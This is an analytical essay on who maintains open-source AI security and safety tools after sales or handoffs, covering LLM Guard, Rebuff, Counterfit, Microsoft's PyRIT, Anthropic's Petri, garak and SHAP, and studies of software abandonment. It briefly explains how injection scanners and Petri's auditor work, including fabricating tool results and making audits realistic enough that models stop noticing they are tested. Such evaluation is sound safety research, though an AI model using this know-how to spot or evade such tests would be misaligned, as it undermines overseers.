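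Snyk acquired researchers and a product, but not necessarily responsibility for AgentDojo. A benchmark from university research can stay with the academics when a related company is sold. Whether Snyk took over AgentDojo depends on who has reviewed changes to it and published new versions since the sale.

A lack of recent changes to a benchmark's repository would not show whether the company had stopped maintaining it. Maintainers may leave a benchmark unchanged on purpose, because researchers need it to stay the same to compare results from year to year.

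### LLM Guard and Rebuff ended in the archive

LLM Guard had a promising start too, but its owner has since stopped maintaining it. It runs inside a working application and checks each prompt before it reaches the model, then each reply before it reaches the user. One of its scanners replaces names and card numbers with placeholders, and another looks for prompt injection. Its last release had 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for replies.

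LLM Guard came from a small team at a start-up, Laiyer AI, rather than from academia. Ecosyste.ms dates the tool's repository to July 2023. On 31 January 2024, Protect AI, a security company in Seattle, announced that it had bought Laiyer. GeekWire's *Seattle startup Protect AI acquires Laiyer AI, makers of LLM Guard* reports that Protect AI gained two employees from the deal.

Protect AI (2024) advertised LLM Guard as an open-source tool with over 2.5 million downloads a month, but those were downloads of Laiyer's language models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The same announcement gives 13,000 downloads for the software itself. That is still respectable for a six-month-old project, and LLM Guard was also the default security scanner for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. As with Promptfoo, there was no sign that the tool was about to be abandoned.

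Protect AI planned to sell a version with extra features. Its president, Daryan Dehghanpisheh, told Security Boulevard that this approach would allow contributions to the free project to continue (*Protect AI Acquires Laiyer AI to Better Secure AI Models*, 2024). Contributions did continue for a while, and new versions came out until May 2025.

Palo Alto Networks (2025), a much larger security company, then bought Protect AI itself, completing the purchase on 22 July 2025. In October, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had finished integrating Protect AI into Prisma AIRS 2.0, its commercial platform for securing AI. It's unclear whether any of LLM Guard's code went into that product, but the free tool got no further releases. Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard*, an entry in the AppSec Santa directory, that the repository is now archived and that Protect AI no longer maintains the tool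 or its models.

The same had already happened to Rebuff, another of Protect AI's free tools. It tried to detect prompt injection by combining simple rules, a language model's judgement and a database of known attacks. In *Rebuff*, a post introducing the tool, LangChain warned that it came with no guarantees for production use and asked readers to help improve it. Cankurt's *Rebuff* credits Protect AI with developing the tool, so Rebuff may be better evidence of how the company treated its free tools than of what happens in a handoff.

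| | Rebuff | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Last release | January 2024 | May 2025 |
| Last change on record | 7 August 2024 | 13 October 2025 |
| Archived | 16 May 2025 | 9 July 2026 |

Rebuff and LLM Guard each went about nine months without a change before their owners archived them, judging by the last-change dates in Ecosyste.ms's entries. The gap may have been shorter for LLM Guard, because Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* describes slow development continuing into early 2026. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product and wants LLM Guard's users to switch, but the article's account of the archiving agrees with Cankurt's.

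A delay like this is dangerous with a security tool because, until the archive notice appeared, a new user who saw a well-known company's name on a free scanner could reasonably assume that someone was adding the latest attacks to it.

When Rebuff was archived in May 2025, LLM Guard was the obvious replacement, because Protect AI had moved its work on prompt injection there. But LLM Guard had its last release that same month, and anyone who switched then had to look for another tool about a year later.

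LLM Guard's last release came out two months before Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI, so the new owner may not be to blame for the tool's end. Protect AI may have been preparing for the sale by then, and Ben connects the slowdown to the purchase. Protect AI may also have already lost interest in the tool, which is plausible given its earlier treatment of Rebuff.

Because LLM Guard has a permissive licence, its users can switch to a version that someone else maintains. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* describes one such fork, whose developer has fixed security holes in the libraries it depends on, repaired several faults and added support for newer versions of Python. However, users have to find the fork and install it under a different name. Its code is in what appears to be one person's GitHub account, so the tool may again depend on a single maintainer, this time without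 the original team. Cankurt recommends moving to other products instead, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails.

### Buyers choose tools that are already doing well

Promptfoo and LLM Guard both had many users when companies bought them, as did garak when its repository moved to NVIDIA. Buyers want a tool that works and a team that has proved it can build one. Even before a sale, investors rarely fund a start-up whose project nobody uses. The struggling tools that most need rescuing are therefore the least likely to be bought.

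If a purchased tool does well later, that is only weak evidence that the buyer helped. Suppose 20 of 100 scanners are thriving and 80 are struggling. Over the next two years, 80% of the thriving scanners and 20% of the struggling ones survive, whoever owns them. Companies buy ten, all from the thriving group.

Eight of the ten purchased scanners survive. Of the 90 that nobody bought, 24 survive, made up of eight of the ten other thriving scanners and 16 of the 80 struggling ones. The survival rates are therefore 80% and 27%, so purchase seems to triple a scanner's chance of survival even though the buyers made no difference. When the purchased scanners are compared only with the other thriving ones, the survival rates are the same, at eight in ten.

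The right comparison for Promptfoo would be a testing tool that had similar funding, staff and popularity in early 2026 but that nobody bought. Without that comparison, Promptfoo's steady releases show that OpenAI hasn't neglected it, but they don't show that it would have done worse alone. It had 23 people and millions of dollars, so it might well have kept up the same pace without OpenAI.

If buyers pick healthy tools, those tools should do better than average even under an indifferent owner, so a failure within a few years counts against the owner. LLM Guard's record is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that a sale can harm a tool than Promptfoo's is that a sale can help one. But it is a single case, and even without the sale, Laiyer might have run out of money or users might have left for a competitor.

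The buyers' businesses may explain part of the difference. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI applications, and some of the same protection was free in LLM Guard, so improving the free tool could have reduced Palo Alto's sales. OpenAI mainly sells access to models, and developers pay for that access when they use Promptfoo to test applications on those models. But OpenAI is also building security testing into Frontier. If customers start paying for Frontier because of that testing, OpenAI's interests will look more like Palo Alto's.

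None of these cases shows a company taking over an academic's neglected tool. Promptfoo and LLM Guard came from engineers and start-ups, and the link between Snyk's purchase and AgentDojo's upkeep is unproven. It's also early to judge Promptfoo, because OpenAI has owned it for less than nine months. LLM Guard, by comparison, was still getting new versions about fifteen months after Protect AI bought it.

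## Safety tools that companies dropped or gave away, and rescues without a company

Updates to a safety tool can stop without any sale. Microsoft wrote Counterfit, a program for attacking machine-learning systems, and still owned it when work on it stopped. So although the sale of LLM Guard's owner is an obvious possible cause of that tool's decline, it may not be the cause.

### Microsoft moved on from Counterfit

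Microsoft built Counterfit for its own security testing and released it as open source in spring 2021. To test a model that recognises road signs, for example, Counterfit makes small changes to a picture of a stop sign, sends it to the model and checks the label it returns. It repeats this until the model mislabels the picture or the attack runs out of tries. Many of Counterfit's attacks came from existing libraries, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and testers could run them all with one set of commands.

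Microsoft supported Counterfit steadily at first, and its *Best practices for AI security risk management* announced improvements to the tool in December 2021. But the last change Ecosyste.ms recorded was on 4 October 2023. Its March 2025 entry lists 24 open issues and only two tagged versions. Microsoft had not archived the repository by then, so visitors saw no notice that work had stopped more than 17 months earlier.

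The likely reason is PyRIT, a newer toolkit for attacking generative AI that Microsoft released in February 2024. Microsoft (2024) explained that for such systems "Counterfit did not meet our needs". A program can easily tell whether an attack on a road-sign model worked, because the model gives one of a fixed set of labels, but a chatbot replies in free text, often over several turns, and someone or something has to judge whether the reply is harmful. Adapting Counterfit for chatbots would have meant replacing much of it.

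Microsoft added that Counterfit "still delivers value for traditional machine learning systems". That was probably true, but Counterfit had by then gone four months without an update. The statement did little to help a bank that used Counterfit to test a fraud detector, since the bank's model hadn't changed and PyRIT did a different job.

A company can end support in this way without anyone deciding to. While its security team uses a tool every week, the team notices faults and has a reason to fix them. Once the team switches to a new tool, only outsiders notice faults in the old one, and answering outsiders is rarely part of anyone's job. A reorganisation can have the same effect. For example, if a company moves the three researchers who maintain a bias audit to a chatbot team, their new manager will judge them on the chatbot, and the audit's bug reports will pile up. There is no sign that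 a reorganisation ended support for Counterfit, since the change in Microsoft's own testing is enough to explain it.

PyRIT has some protection against the same fate. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes how the company built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its commercial platform for developing AI applications. Customers would complain if PyRIT broke, much as NVIDIA's customers would if garak broke inside NeMo Evaluator. Their complaints help protect the parts of a tool that the product uses, for as long as the company sells the product.

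Meanwhile people kept finding Counterfit. OECD's *Counterfit*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists 942 stars for it, 100 more than in March 2025. The entry describes the tool as a way to find weaknesses in a system before deployment and doesn't mention that development has stalled. The OECD doesn't vet or endorse the tools it lists, so readers have to check for themselves whether anyone still maintains them. As with LLM Guard, popularity and a well-known owner could mislead a newcomer.

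### Anthropic gave Petri away while still using it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handed over Petri, a safety tool that it still relied on. Petri uses one AI model to audit another. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and says it has used Petri in the safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An audit starts with a *seed*, a short description of a situation to test. One built-in seed tests whether a model will flatter a user having a manic episode. An auditor model invents the user, writes the target model's instructions and starts a conversation. It can also make up the results when the target tries to use a tool, such as a search engine. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A third model, the judge, then reads the whole exchange and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in measures, with reasons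 for each score.

Running the full set of more than 170 seeds, at up to 30 turns each, takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model provider fees, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation.

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes tools for evaluating AI. Anthropic said it wanted to keep Petri "independent of any AI lab" so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral. If Petri gave Claude better scores than a rival's model, the rival could point out that Anthropic wrote the test. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic gave up direct control of a tool that it used on its own models.

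Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had introduced 70 new scenarios in January, less than four months before the handover, and the company needed the tool for its own releases, so this was not a rescue. Anthropic could evidently maintain the tool, but its ownership made the results less credible, and more engineers at the company would not have fixed that.

### Who does the work on Petri now

Petri's documentation describes the tool as a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the Red Team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had already used Petri to check whether models would sabotage AI research. The British government therefore presumably pays for some of the work through AISI staff salaries.

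A nonprofit can depend on one person as much as a university project can, and Meridian Labs seems to depend heavily on JJ Allaire, one of its founders. Allaire also created Inspect, the evaluation toolkit that Petri now runs on. PyPI lists 15 packages under Allaire's account, including Inspect, Petri and Petri's two add-ons, Bloom and Dish. Other people may also have publishing rights, so the list doesn't prove that the work would stop if Allaire left.

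Inspect has much broader support. AISI, which released it to the public in May 2024, reports more than 240 contributors. METR, which evaluates AI models, builds its testing platform on Inspect and contributes improvements to it. If Meridian Labs ran into trouble, several well-funded bodies would have reasons to maintain Inspect, and some could probably maintain Petri too.

It's less clear who pays Meridian Labs. Anthropic did not mention money or staff in its announcement, and the documentation names Petri's collaborators but no funders. If Anthropic pays for the work, it keeps some influence over it. Otherwise, Meridian Labs has to find other funders, who are often reluctant to pay for maintenance.

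The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, have had to look for outside money even though governments use their work. They raise funds on Manifund, a website for charitable projects. In Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, they list AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and METR among their users, and write that they work on shared tools and good practice "when capacity is available".

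Even so, the early record of upkeep is good. The Meridian Labs changelog has nine entries for Petri 3.0, and some of the fixes address the kind of fault that makes a neglected scanner dangerous. Petri used to crash if the judge refused to score a disturbing conversation, but now it keeps the transcript and leaves the score blank. It also prints a warning if an audit ends without any successful reply from the target. Both changes make users less likely to mistake a failed test for evidence that a model is safe.

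Another fix changed how Petri describes tools to models, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok had rejected the old format. This is slight evidence that Meridian Labs supports users of models from Anthropic's competitors. However, the documentation's example commands use Claude models as both auditor and judge. Users can choose other models, but many copy the example.

The PyPI page for *Inspect Petri*, from the small nonprofit Meridian Labs, warns that most commands still work but some programs written for version 2.0 will not, and explains how to install the old version. PyPI also holds a verifiable record linking the package to the code in Meridian Labs' repository, a security feature that the latest version of NVIDIA's garak lacks.

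Outside researchers have kept building on Petri. *A multi agent extension for Petri* adapts it to situations with several AI agents and names Meridian Labs as the current maintainer. Anthropic has stayed involved too. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a collaboration that included Anthropic and AISI, introduced Dish, which runs audits inside the software that surrounds a real coding agent. Dish, combined with a method for revising the auditor's messages, tripled how often audits won realism comparisons. Models were also much less likely to remark that they were being tested.

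Meridian Labs was still active on 19 November, when it released *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026), a related package of coding agents. But Meridian Labs has had Petri for only seven months, and the hardest test will come when an important funder or developer leaves.

### A foundation supplies a home but seldom the engineers

IBM took a similar step in 2020, when it gave the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to a Linux Foundation body now called LF AI & Data. The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. It can hold a project's name, set rules for making decisions and give rival companies a place to work together, but it doesn't usually employ people to fix the code.

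IBM's researchers kept doing much of the maintenance after the transfer, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for part of the development. The toolbox therefore had a more neutral host but still depended on IBM's willingness to pay staff. If IBM had reassigned those researchers, the foundation's rules would have made it easier for another company to take over the maintenance, but couldn't have required one to.

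In July 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops and shares open security tools for AI. It had more than 100 partners, including Microsoft, Snyk and Palo Alto Networks, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*. On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over the Alliance, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* reports.

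The Alliance is a forum, though, and moving it did not move all of NVIDIA's security tools. Neither account mentions garak. At the launch, NVIDIA listed its contributions as models, data and research on the software around AI agents, including a new framework called NOOA. One of the Alliance's active projects proposes that companies report AI incidents and near misses in confidence and turn the lessons into shared safeguards. garak's repository is still under NVIDIA's own account, so NVIDIA decides which changes go in and who can approve them.

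NVIDIA could give garak to the foundation later, and the Alliance would be an obvious place for it. Users would then have more protection against decisions that favour NVIDIA's products. But the same few employees would probably still do most of the work, so cuts at NVIDIA could still affect the scanner.

### Volunteers revived SHAP

The clearest rescue among these cases did not involve a company taking over. SHAP is a library that explains individual predictions. Scott Lundberg started it as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and described the method with Su-In Lee in 2017. SHAP splits a prediction into parts that add up:

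prediction = average prediction + contribution of each input

Suppose a lender's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20% and one applicant's at 35%. SHAP might attribute +18 points to the applicant's debts and −3 to their income (20 + 18 − 3 = 35). To split the difference fairly, it averages the change each input makes across every possible order of adding the inputs. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so SHAP uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

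SHAP became one of the most widely used explanation tools, but it went about a year without a release after June 2022. In December 2022, NumPy, the numerical library SHAP depends on, removed some old names that SHAP's code still used. People who installed the latest versions of both could get an error instead of an explanation. The fix was simple, but only someone with publishing rights could release it.

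Microsoft had hired Lundberg by then, as NVIDIA later hired garak's author. But SHAP, though popular, stayed in Lundberg's personal account and never got a permanent company team. Hiring a tool's author helps the tool only if the employer also sets aside time for work on it.

Volunteers collected fixes in a community fork of SHAP. They then gained write access to the original repository, merged the fork back into it and released version 0.42.0 in July 2023. The repository moved to a shared account in the project's name. Users kept the same install command and mostly the same code, and the volunteers kept releasing new versions in 2024 and 2025.

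SHAP passes all three tests for a rescue more convincingly than garak does. The long gap and the broken installations came before the handoff, the new maintainers did the work, and users got back the tool they knew. In the year before the volunteers' release, Lundberg had not returned and Microsoft had not stepped in. Either might have done so later, Microsoft perhaps to avoid embarrassment, but users with broken software needed a fix at once.

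The community fork also let the volunteers show what they could do. An author who hands over a security or explanation tool has to trust others with code that runs on thousands of computers. The people who took over SHAP were already known through months of public repairs.

### A nonprofit took over the Gym library from OpenAI

Gym is general research software, not a safety tool, but its history is the opposite of the usual one, in which a company rescues an academic project. OpenAI released Gym in 2016 as a standard way to connect a learning program to a task, such as a video game. The program chooses an action, and Gym returns the game's new state and a reward. Thousands of research projects came to rely on this format.

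OpenAI then turned to other work and let Gym's maintenance lapse. In 2021 a group led by Jordan Terry, then a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, took over the maintenance. In October 2022 the group announced the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit for this kind of software, and moved its work to a fork called Gymnasium. The old repository now directs users to Gymnasium.

The new maintainers also fixed a long-standing flaw. Gym had used a single signal for the end of a game, so a program couldn't easily distinguish a loss from running out of time. A learning program needs this distinction because running out of time doesn't indicate how good the player's position was. The maintainers split the signal in two, which was better for research but broke older code.

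Users of Gymnasium also had to install a package with a new name and change a line in their programs. SHAP's users did not have to, because the volunteers gained access to the original project. When the old owner keeps the name, even a successful rescue leaves some users on software that nobody updates.

### Money, staff and the freedom to leave

If a host loses interest in a tool, its users and developers need to be able to continue it elsewhere. Garak, Petri, Counterfit and SHAP all have permissive licences, so anyone can copy their code, but they may not get the name, the publishing rights or the help of the people who understand the code.

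| Host | Money | Staff | Freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (garak, Counterfit) | Often ample, but one firm can withdraw it | Paid employees, whom the firm can reassign | Anyone can fork the code; the company keeps the repository and usually the publishing rights |
| Nonprofit (Petri, Gymnasium) | Grants, donations and partners' budgets | A small core, with partners' staff or volunteers | Anyone can fork the code; the nonprofit keeps the project accounts |
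| Volunteers (SHAP) | Little or none | People with other jobs, who may leave at any time | Anyone can fork the code; a shared account makes succession easier |

A company's advantage is greatest for tools that need constant work. In the autumn of 2026, garak's maintainers merged 45 changes in 61 days. If each change took four hours to write, review and test, the work came to about 20 hours a week. One employee could do that in half a working week, but it would take seven volunteers working three hours each, and someone would have to coordinate them.

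SHAP is easier for volunteers to maintain than a security scanner like garak because its central method, published in 2017, doesn't go out of date. Both tools have to be kept working with new versions of other software, but a scanner also needs a steady supply of new attacks. SHAP shows that a safety tool can recover without a company, but it is weaker evidence that volunteers could have kept garak current.

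Counterfit suggests how a company could do less harm when it stops maintaining a tool. When Microsoft introduced PyRIT in February 2024, it knew that its own testers needed something other than Counterfit. It could have put a notice on Counterfit's repository then and invited users of older kinds of model to take over, as LLMFuzzer's maintainers did with their tool. Nobody might have volunteered, but users would at least have known that they needed to look for another tool.

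## What studies of open-source projects show about abandonment and company control

New maintainers took over SHAP after its author moved on, but nobody took over Counterfit. A few cases can't show which outcome is more common, or whether a company's involvement changes the odds. Researchers have studied both questions in samples of up to tens of thousands of projects. Nearly all of that software has nothing to do with AI safety, so how well the results apply to AI safety tools depends on which projects each study included.

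### How often projects lose their key developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, began with the 500 most-starred GitHub projects in each of six programming languages. They removed those that had incomplete histories, had less than two years of activity, weren't software, or were already marked as unmaintained. That left 1,932 projects.

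The researchers estimated each project's *truck factor*, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble. They identified each file's main authors by looking at who had created it and who had changed it most. The key developers were the smallest group who together were main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, there was only one key developer.

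A project lost its key developers if all of them had made their last commit at least a year before the project's most recent one. This happened to 315 projects, or 16%. Of these losses, 59% came in the first two years of development.

Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning somebody new became a key developer. One person was enough in 86% of recoveries, and 64% of all recoveries happened within a year of the old key developers leaving. In about half of the recovered projects, all the new key developers had contributed before the old ones left.

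Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the people who took over, and 33 replied. About half had stepped in because they used the software themselves, and only 13% said they were paid to contribute. Five said that getting access to the main repository was an obstacle, as it was for SHAP's volunteers. Most of these recoveries therefore look more like SHAP's than like a corporate adoption, although some of the unpaid developers used the software in their jobs and may have fixed it during working hours.

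The 16% is probably too low for safety tools, and the 41% too high. Under the one-year rule, a project counts as a loss only if someone keeps committing after the key developers stop, so a project whose sole author stops and has no other contributors isn't counted. LLMFuzzer would have dropped out even sooner because of its notice. The sample also contains only very popular projects, which have more users who might step in.

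Counts of abandonment can also be too high, because some developers return after a long break. *Myth* (2024) cites research that puts a core developer's chance of returning to an abandoned project at between 35% and 55%. In Avelino and colleagues' data, about 18% of key developers had at some point returned after more than a year without a commit.

Garak would appear in neither figure. Its author kept contributing after NVIDIA hired him, so by this measure the project had no loss to recover from. The figures would also miss any other tool whose author was hired by a company before they stopped contributing, so they can't show how many abandonments companies prevent.

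### Universities and companies as signs of survival

In *Ecosystem-Level Determinants of Sustained Activity in Open-Source Projects*, Valiev, Vasilescu and Herbsleb (2018) studied which Python packages stay active. Their sample is a closer match for AI safety tools, most of which are written in Python. They followed 46,547 packages from PyPI and called a package dormant if it had averaged less than one commit a month in the year before its latest commit. They then estimated how the risk of dormancy varied with a package's features, holding constant others such as its age and number of contributors.

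Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, similarly studied abandonment in 18,247 scientific projects. They used language models to identify these projects from their own descriptions, and counted a project as abandoned after six months without a commit.

| Feature of the project | Difference in risk of going inactive |
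|---|---|
| Python packages: over 10% of commits from university addresses | No clear difference in the first six months; 25% lower later |
| Python packages: over 10% of commits from company addresses | Odds 51% higher in the first six months; risk 15% higher later |
| Python packages: repository under an organisation's account | Odds 45% lower in the first six months; risk 23% lower later |
| Scientific projects: a core author with a US academic address | 8% higher |
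| Scientific projects: a core author with a US government address | 14% lower |

If 20 of 100 ordinary Python packages go dormant in a year, the later-stage figures imply that about 15 of 100 similar packages with university involvement would do so, and about 23 of 100 with company involvement.

This is some evidence against the idea that companies rescue academic tools, since the academic packages were already doing better. But Valiev and colleagues' "commercial" group includes all organisational email domains except universities', even those of open-source foundations. Their results are also correlations. For example, a company might publish code it needs for one product and stop maintaining it once the product ships, which would raise the abandonment figure for commercial packages without harming any project the company had taken over.

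Their interviews with ten maintainers suggest another explanation. Several thought companies bring resources but don't stay. One maintainer welcomed company engineers but wouldn't give them essential work, because they "will have a finite time with us".

The two studies seem to disagree about universities, but they use different comparisons. A typical PyPI package is small and often a hobby project, so a research group looks stable by comparison. Malviya Thakur and colleagues compared academics with other people who write scientific software, including staff at national laboratories who may have permanent jobs, and found that the academics' projects were slightly more likely to be abandoned. Scientific software as a whole had an 8% lower risk of abandonment than other software projects of similar size and age.

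The code's purpose made a much larger difference. Over a 15-year window, code written for a single publication stayed active for an average of 3.94 years, compared with 6.52 years for tools that serve one field and 7.44 years for general scientific infrastructure. Computer science projects had the shortest average of any field, and more recently founded projects were at greater risk of becoming inactive. Many academic safety tools are recent computer science projects that began with a paper, so they share several traits associated with a shorter life.

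Even so, this sample excludes the smallest academic tools. It includes only projects with more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. A scanner that one doctoral student wrote and then left is the kind of tool that most needs someone to take it over, but it would usually fail at least one of these conditions.

The result on organisation accounts is the most encouraging one for handoffs, because garak and SHAP both moved from a personal account to a shared one. But moving a repository takes minutes and doesn't by itself fix any faults. Projects with several committed maintainers are also more likely to set up a shared account, which could explain much of the difference.

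### What happens to outsiders under company control

If a company puts three engineers on a tool that two volunteers have maintained in the evenings, output rises quickly. The engineers can review changes all day. They also settle many questions in meetings the volunteers don't attend, so a volunteer who proposes a feature may find that the team has already planned something else. Some volunteers will be glad of the help, but others will lose interest, and newcomers may not see why they should work for free on a company's project.

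The best evidence on company control comes from three open-source application servers, which are programs that run business software written in Java. Red Hat backed JBoss, IBM backed Geronimo, and the French computer company Bull backed JOnAS. *Inflow and Retention in OSS Communities with Commercial Involvement* (Zhou, Mockus and colleagues, 2016) reports that fewer outsiders joined when a company had full control and was heavily involved, though contributors stayed longer. Where a company shared control, more outsiders joined as its involvement grew.

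*How commercial involvement affects open source projects* (Ma, Zhou and Riehle, 2013) examined who reported faults in the same three projects. In JBoss's early years, when its founder's small company offered support services, outsiders filed almost 70% of the reports. After Red Hat bought the business in 2006, outsiders filed 10%.

The number of reports from outsiders stayed fairly stable, and their share fell mainly because employees filed so many more. Fewer individual outsiders reported faults, but some of those who stopped had probably moved to JBoss's forum, which had become the place to ask for help. A company can therefore make a community appear to shrink just by adding its own work to the total.

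Ma and colleagues also checked whether faults got fixed sooner, which matters more to users. Their summary suggests that company involvement speeds up fixes, but they found no obvious trend as involvement grew. The company's business seemed to matter more. JBoss's developers resolved outsiders' reports faster than their own, probably because those outsiders were potential customers for paid support. In the other two projects, developers resolved their own reports faster.

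These are three large projects from before 2011, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to what would happen with a small security scanner. The difference between full and shared control is a more useful guide. Garak gained contributors under NVIDIA's full control, but growing demand may have hidden any discouraging effect of that control. People who add a single attack to a scanner may also care little about who runs it.

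Zhang, He and Zhou (2022), in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, report that 490 companies took part in the first 18 versions of OpenStack, a collection of programs for running cloud services, and that company staff made about 90% of the commits. In about 70% of the projects in each version, one company did most of the work.

Projects with a dominant company had fewer volunteers and fewer other companies. Projects with a wider mix of companies tended to have more volunteers. In a survey of 34 OpenStack developers, 18 thought a dominant company kept other companies away. One said that smaller participants feared becoming "free labor to the main sponsor".

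*Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022) found that OpenStack projects dominated by one company were less likely to survive, according to the results Wilson (2024) quotes from it. But decline can also cause dominance. One of the five patterns of dominance in that research is "last remaining", in which a company may come to dominate a failing project because the others left first. A simple correlation can't distinguish this from a company driving the others away.

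Zhang and colleagues suggest that a community should start to worry when one company makes more than half of the commits. Garak is well past that point, judging by its release notes. The threshold is a sensible warning sign for OpenStack, which involves hundreds of companies, but it is less informative for a small safety tool, because such a tool would often be dominated by a single professor if no company dominated it.

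### When the company leaves

More than half of the companies that joined OpenStack in a given version later withdrew, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some had reached their goals, and others had given up on them. Rackspace, for example, started a networking project called quark in OpenStack's seventh version and withdrew from it in the fifteenth, and the project has been inactive since.

Volunteers usually leave one at a time, so those who remain can learn the departing person's part of the code. But a company can withdraw most of a project's maintainers in a single week. The software may also have grown too large under the company for anyone but a full-time team to maintain, leaving the remaining volunteers with more work than they had before the company arrived.

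Németh and Wachs (2025), in *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, measured the effects of one sudden exit. The software company Mozilla had developed the programming language Rust and was its best-known backer. On 11 August 2020 it laid off many of the people who worked on it. Németh and Wachs followed more than 24,000 Rust libraries before and after that date and fitted this model to each week's activity:

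log(activity) = a + b × week + c × after + d × (week × after) + seasonal adjustment

Here "after" is 0 before the layoffs and 1 afterwards. The term *b* is the earlier growth trend, *c* is the immediate jump or drop, and *d* is the change in the weekly trend. For the number of new developers, *c* was −0.094 and *d* was −0.010. Twenty weeks after the layoffs, the total effect was −0.094 − (20 × 0.010) = −0.294, or about 25% fewer new developers than under the earlier trend.

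Commits immediately fell by 9%. People with Mozilla email addresses had made only 1.1% of all commits in the first half of 2020, so most of the drop must have come from other developers. The number of new projects was also more than 20% below trend after 20 weeks, but existing developers didn't leave at a higher rate than before.

The laid-off developers' commits fell by roughly half but were back to the expected level within 20 weeks. The decline in work on Rust was greatest among people who had never worked closely with Mozilla's team. Németh and Wachs think that Mozilla's support had given people confidence that Rust would last, and that this mattered most to those who had invested little in it.

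The estimate had no comparison group, however. It assumes that Rust would have kept growing at its earlier rate, so the estimated effect of the layoffs would include the effects of anything else that changed in August 2020. By February 2021, Amazon, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla had announced a foundation to look after the language.

A safety tool is unlikely to have five large companies ready to support it if its main backer leaves. If NVIDIA dropped garak, the direct loss would also be much larger than Rust's, because NVIDIA's staff do most of the work. The effect on newcomers probably applies to safety tools too, since a researcher with a new attack to publish would rather add it to a scanner that looks likely to last. For the same reason, a company's backing helps attract contributors while the company stays.

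### Most users keep an abandoned dependency

*An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) summarises research by Courtney Miller and colleagues on abandoned packages in npm, the main package index for JavaScript. Abandonment was common even among widely used packages, and it directly exposed hundreds of thousands of other projects. Most of those projects never removed or replaced the abandoned package, but they were more likely to do so if its maintainers had publicly announced that they had stopped maintaining it.

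Popularity doesn't seem to protect a package from abandonment either. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) found that about 496,000 of 801,000 npm packages had no release in the previous 12 months. The researchers expected popular packages to be abandoned less often but found no support for this. They warn that their measure also counts finished packages as abandoned.

How well this applies to a safety tool depends on how people use it. A security tester starts garak by hand and reads the report, so they have a fair chance of noticing that something is out of date. LLM Guard runs unseen inside another program, much like an npm package, so its users were less likely to notice its decline.

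Handing a project to a stranger can be worse than abandoning it. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, passed it to someone who had offered to help, and the new maintainer added code that stole cryptocurrency. A tired author has good reason to prefer a well-known company to an unknown volunteer, because the company is easy to identify and has a reputation to lose. A malicious maintainer is a particularly serious risk for a security scanner, because users often give the scanner passwords and access to systems they haven't yet secured.

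### How to isolate a company's effect

None of these results separates the effect of a takeover from companies' preference for healthy tools. A fair test would compare tools that companies took over with similar tools that no company took over, both before and after the takeover.

Researchers would first need a list of takeovers that includes the failures. If they started from the tools that companies maintain today, they would miss LLM Guard. They would then date each takeover from when the company first paid a maintainer, which for garak was well before the repository moved.

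Next, they would match each adopted tool with one or more others, using only information from before that date. The tools should be similar in age, purpose, number of active maintainers and backlog of unanswered reports. Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues (2022) found in *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* that projects with large teams, major releases and frequent changes were more likely to survive, so the match should cover those too. It should also include recent growth, since a tool that is gaining users is a better prospect than one of the same size that is losing them.

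The company's effect is then the change in the adopted tools minus the change in the others:

effect = (adopted after − adopted before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the adopted tools took 30 days to fix a typical fault before the takeover and 12 days afterwards, while the matched tools went from 28 days to 20 over the same period. The effect of the takeover is (12 − 30) − (20 − 28) = −10 days. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the improvement as 18 days, because the fix time would probably have fallen by eight days anyway.

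This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the takeover. Researchers can check whether the groups were changing at similar rates beforehand, but they can't see every relevant factor, such as a professor's private decision to quit or a company's knowledge that a tool is about to become important. Tools whose authors turned down a company's job offer would make an especially good comparison, because a company wanted those too. So would tools that a company adopted two or three years later, if researchers used only their records from before the adoption.

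The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of matched projects. Commits are easy to count but can overstate maintenance, because a company's staff may split their work into smaller pieces and automated programs can make changes that no person reviews. *showing our work* (2026) warns that such programs increasingly make neglected projects look active. It also lists several Python packages that have the lowest possible maintenance score but are finished rather than neglected, and at least 90,000 other packages depend on each of them. For a scanner, better measures would be how long outsiders wait for a reply from a person and how soon the tool works again after a provider retires a model.

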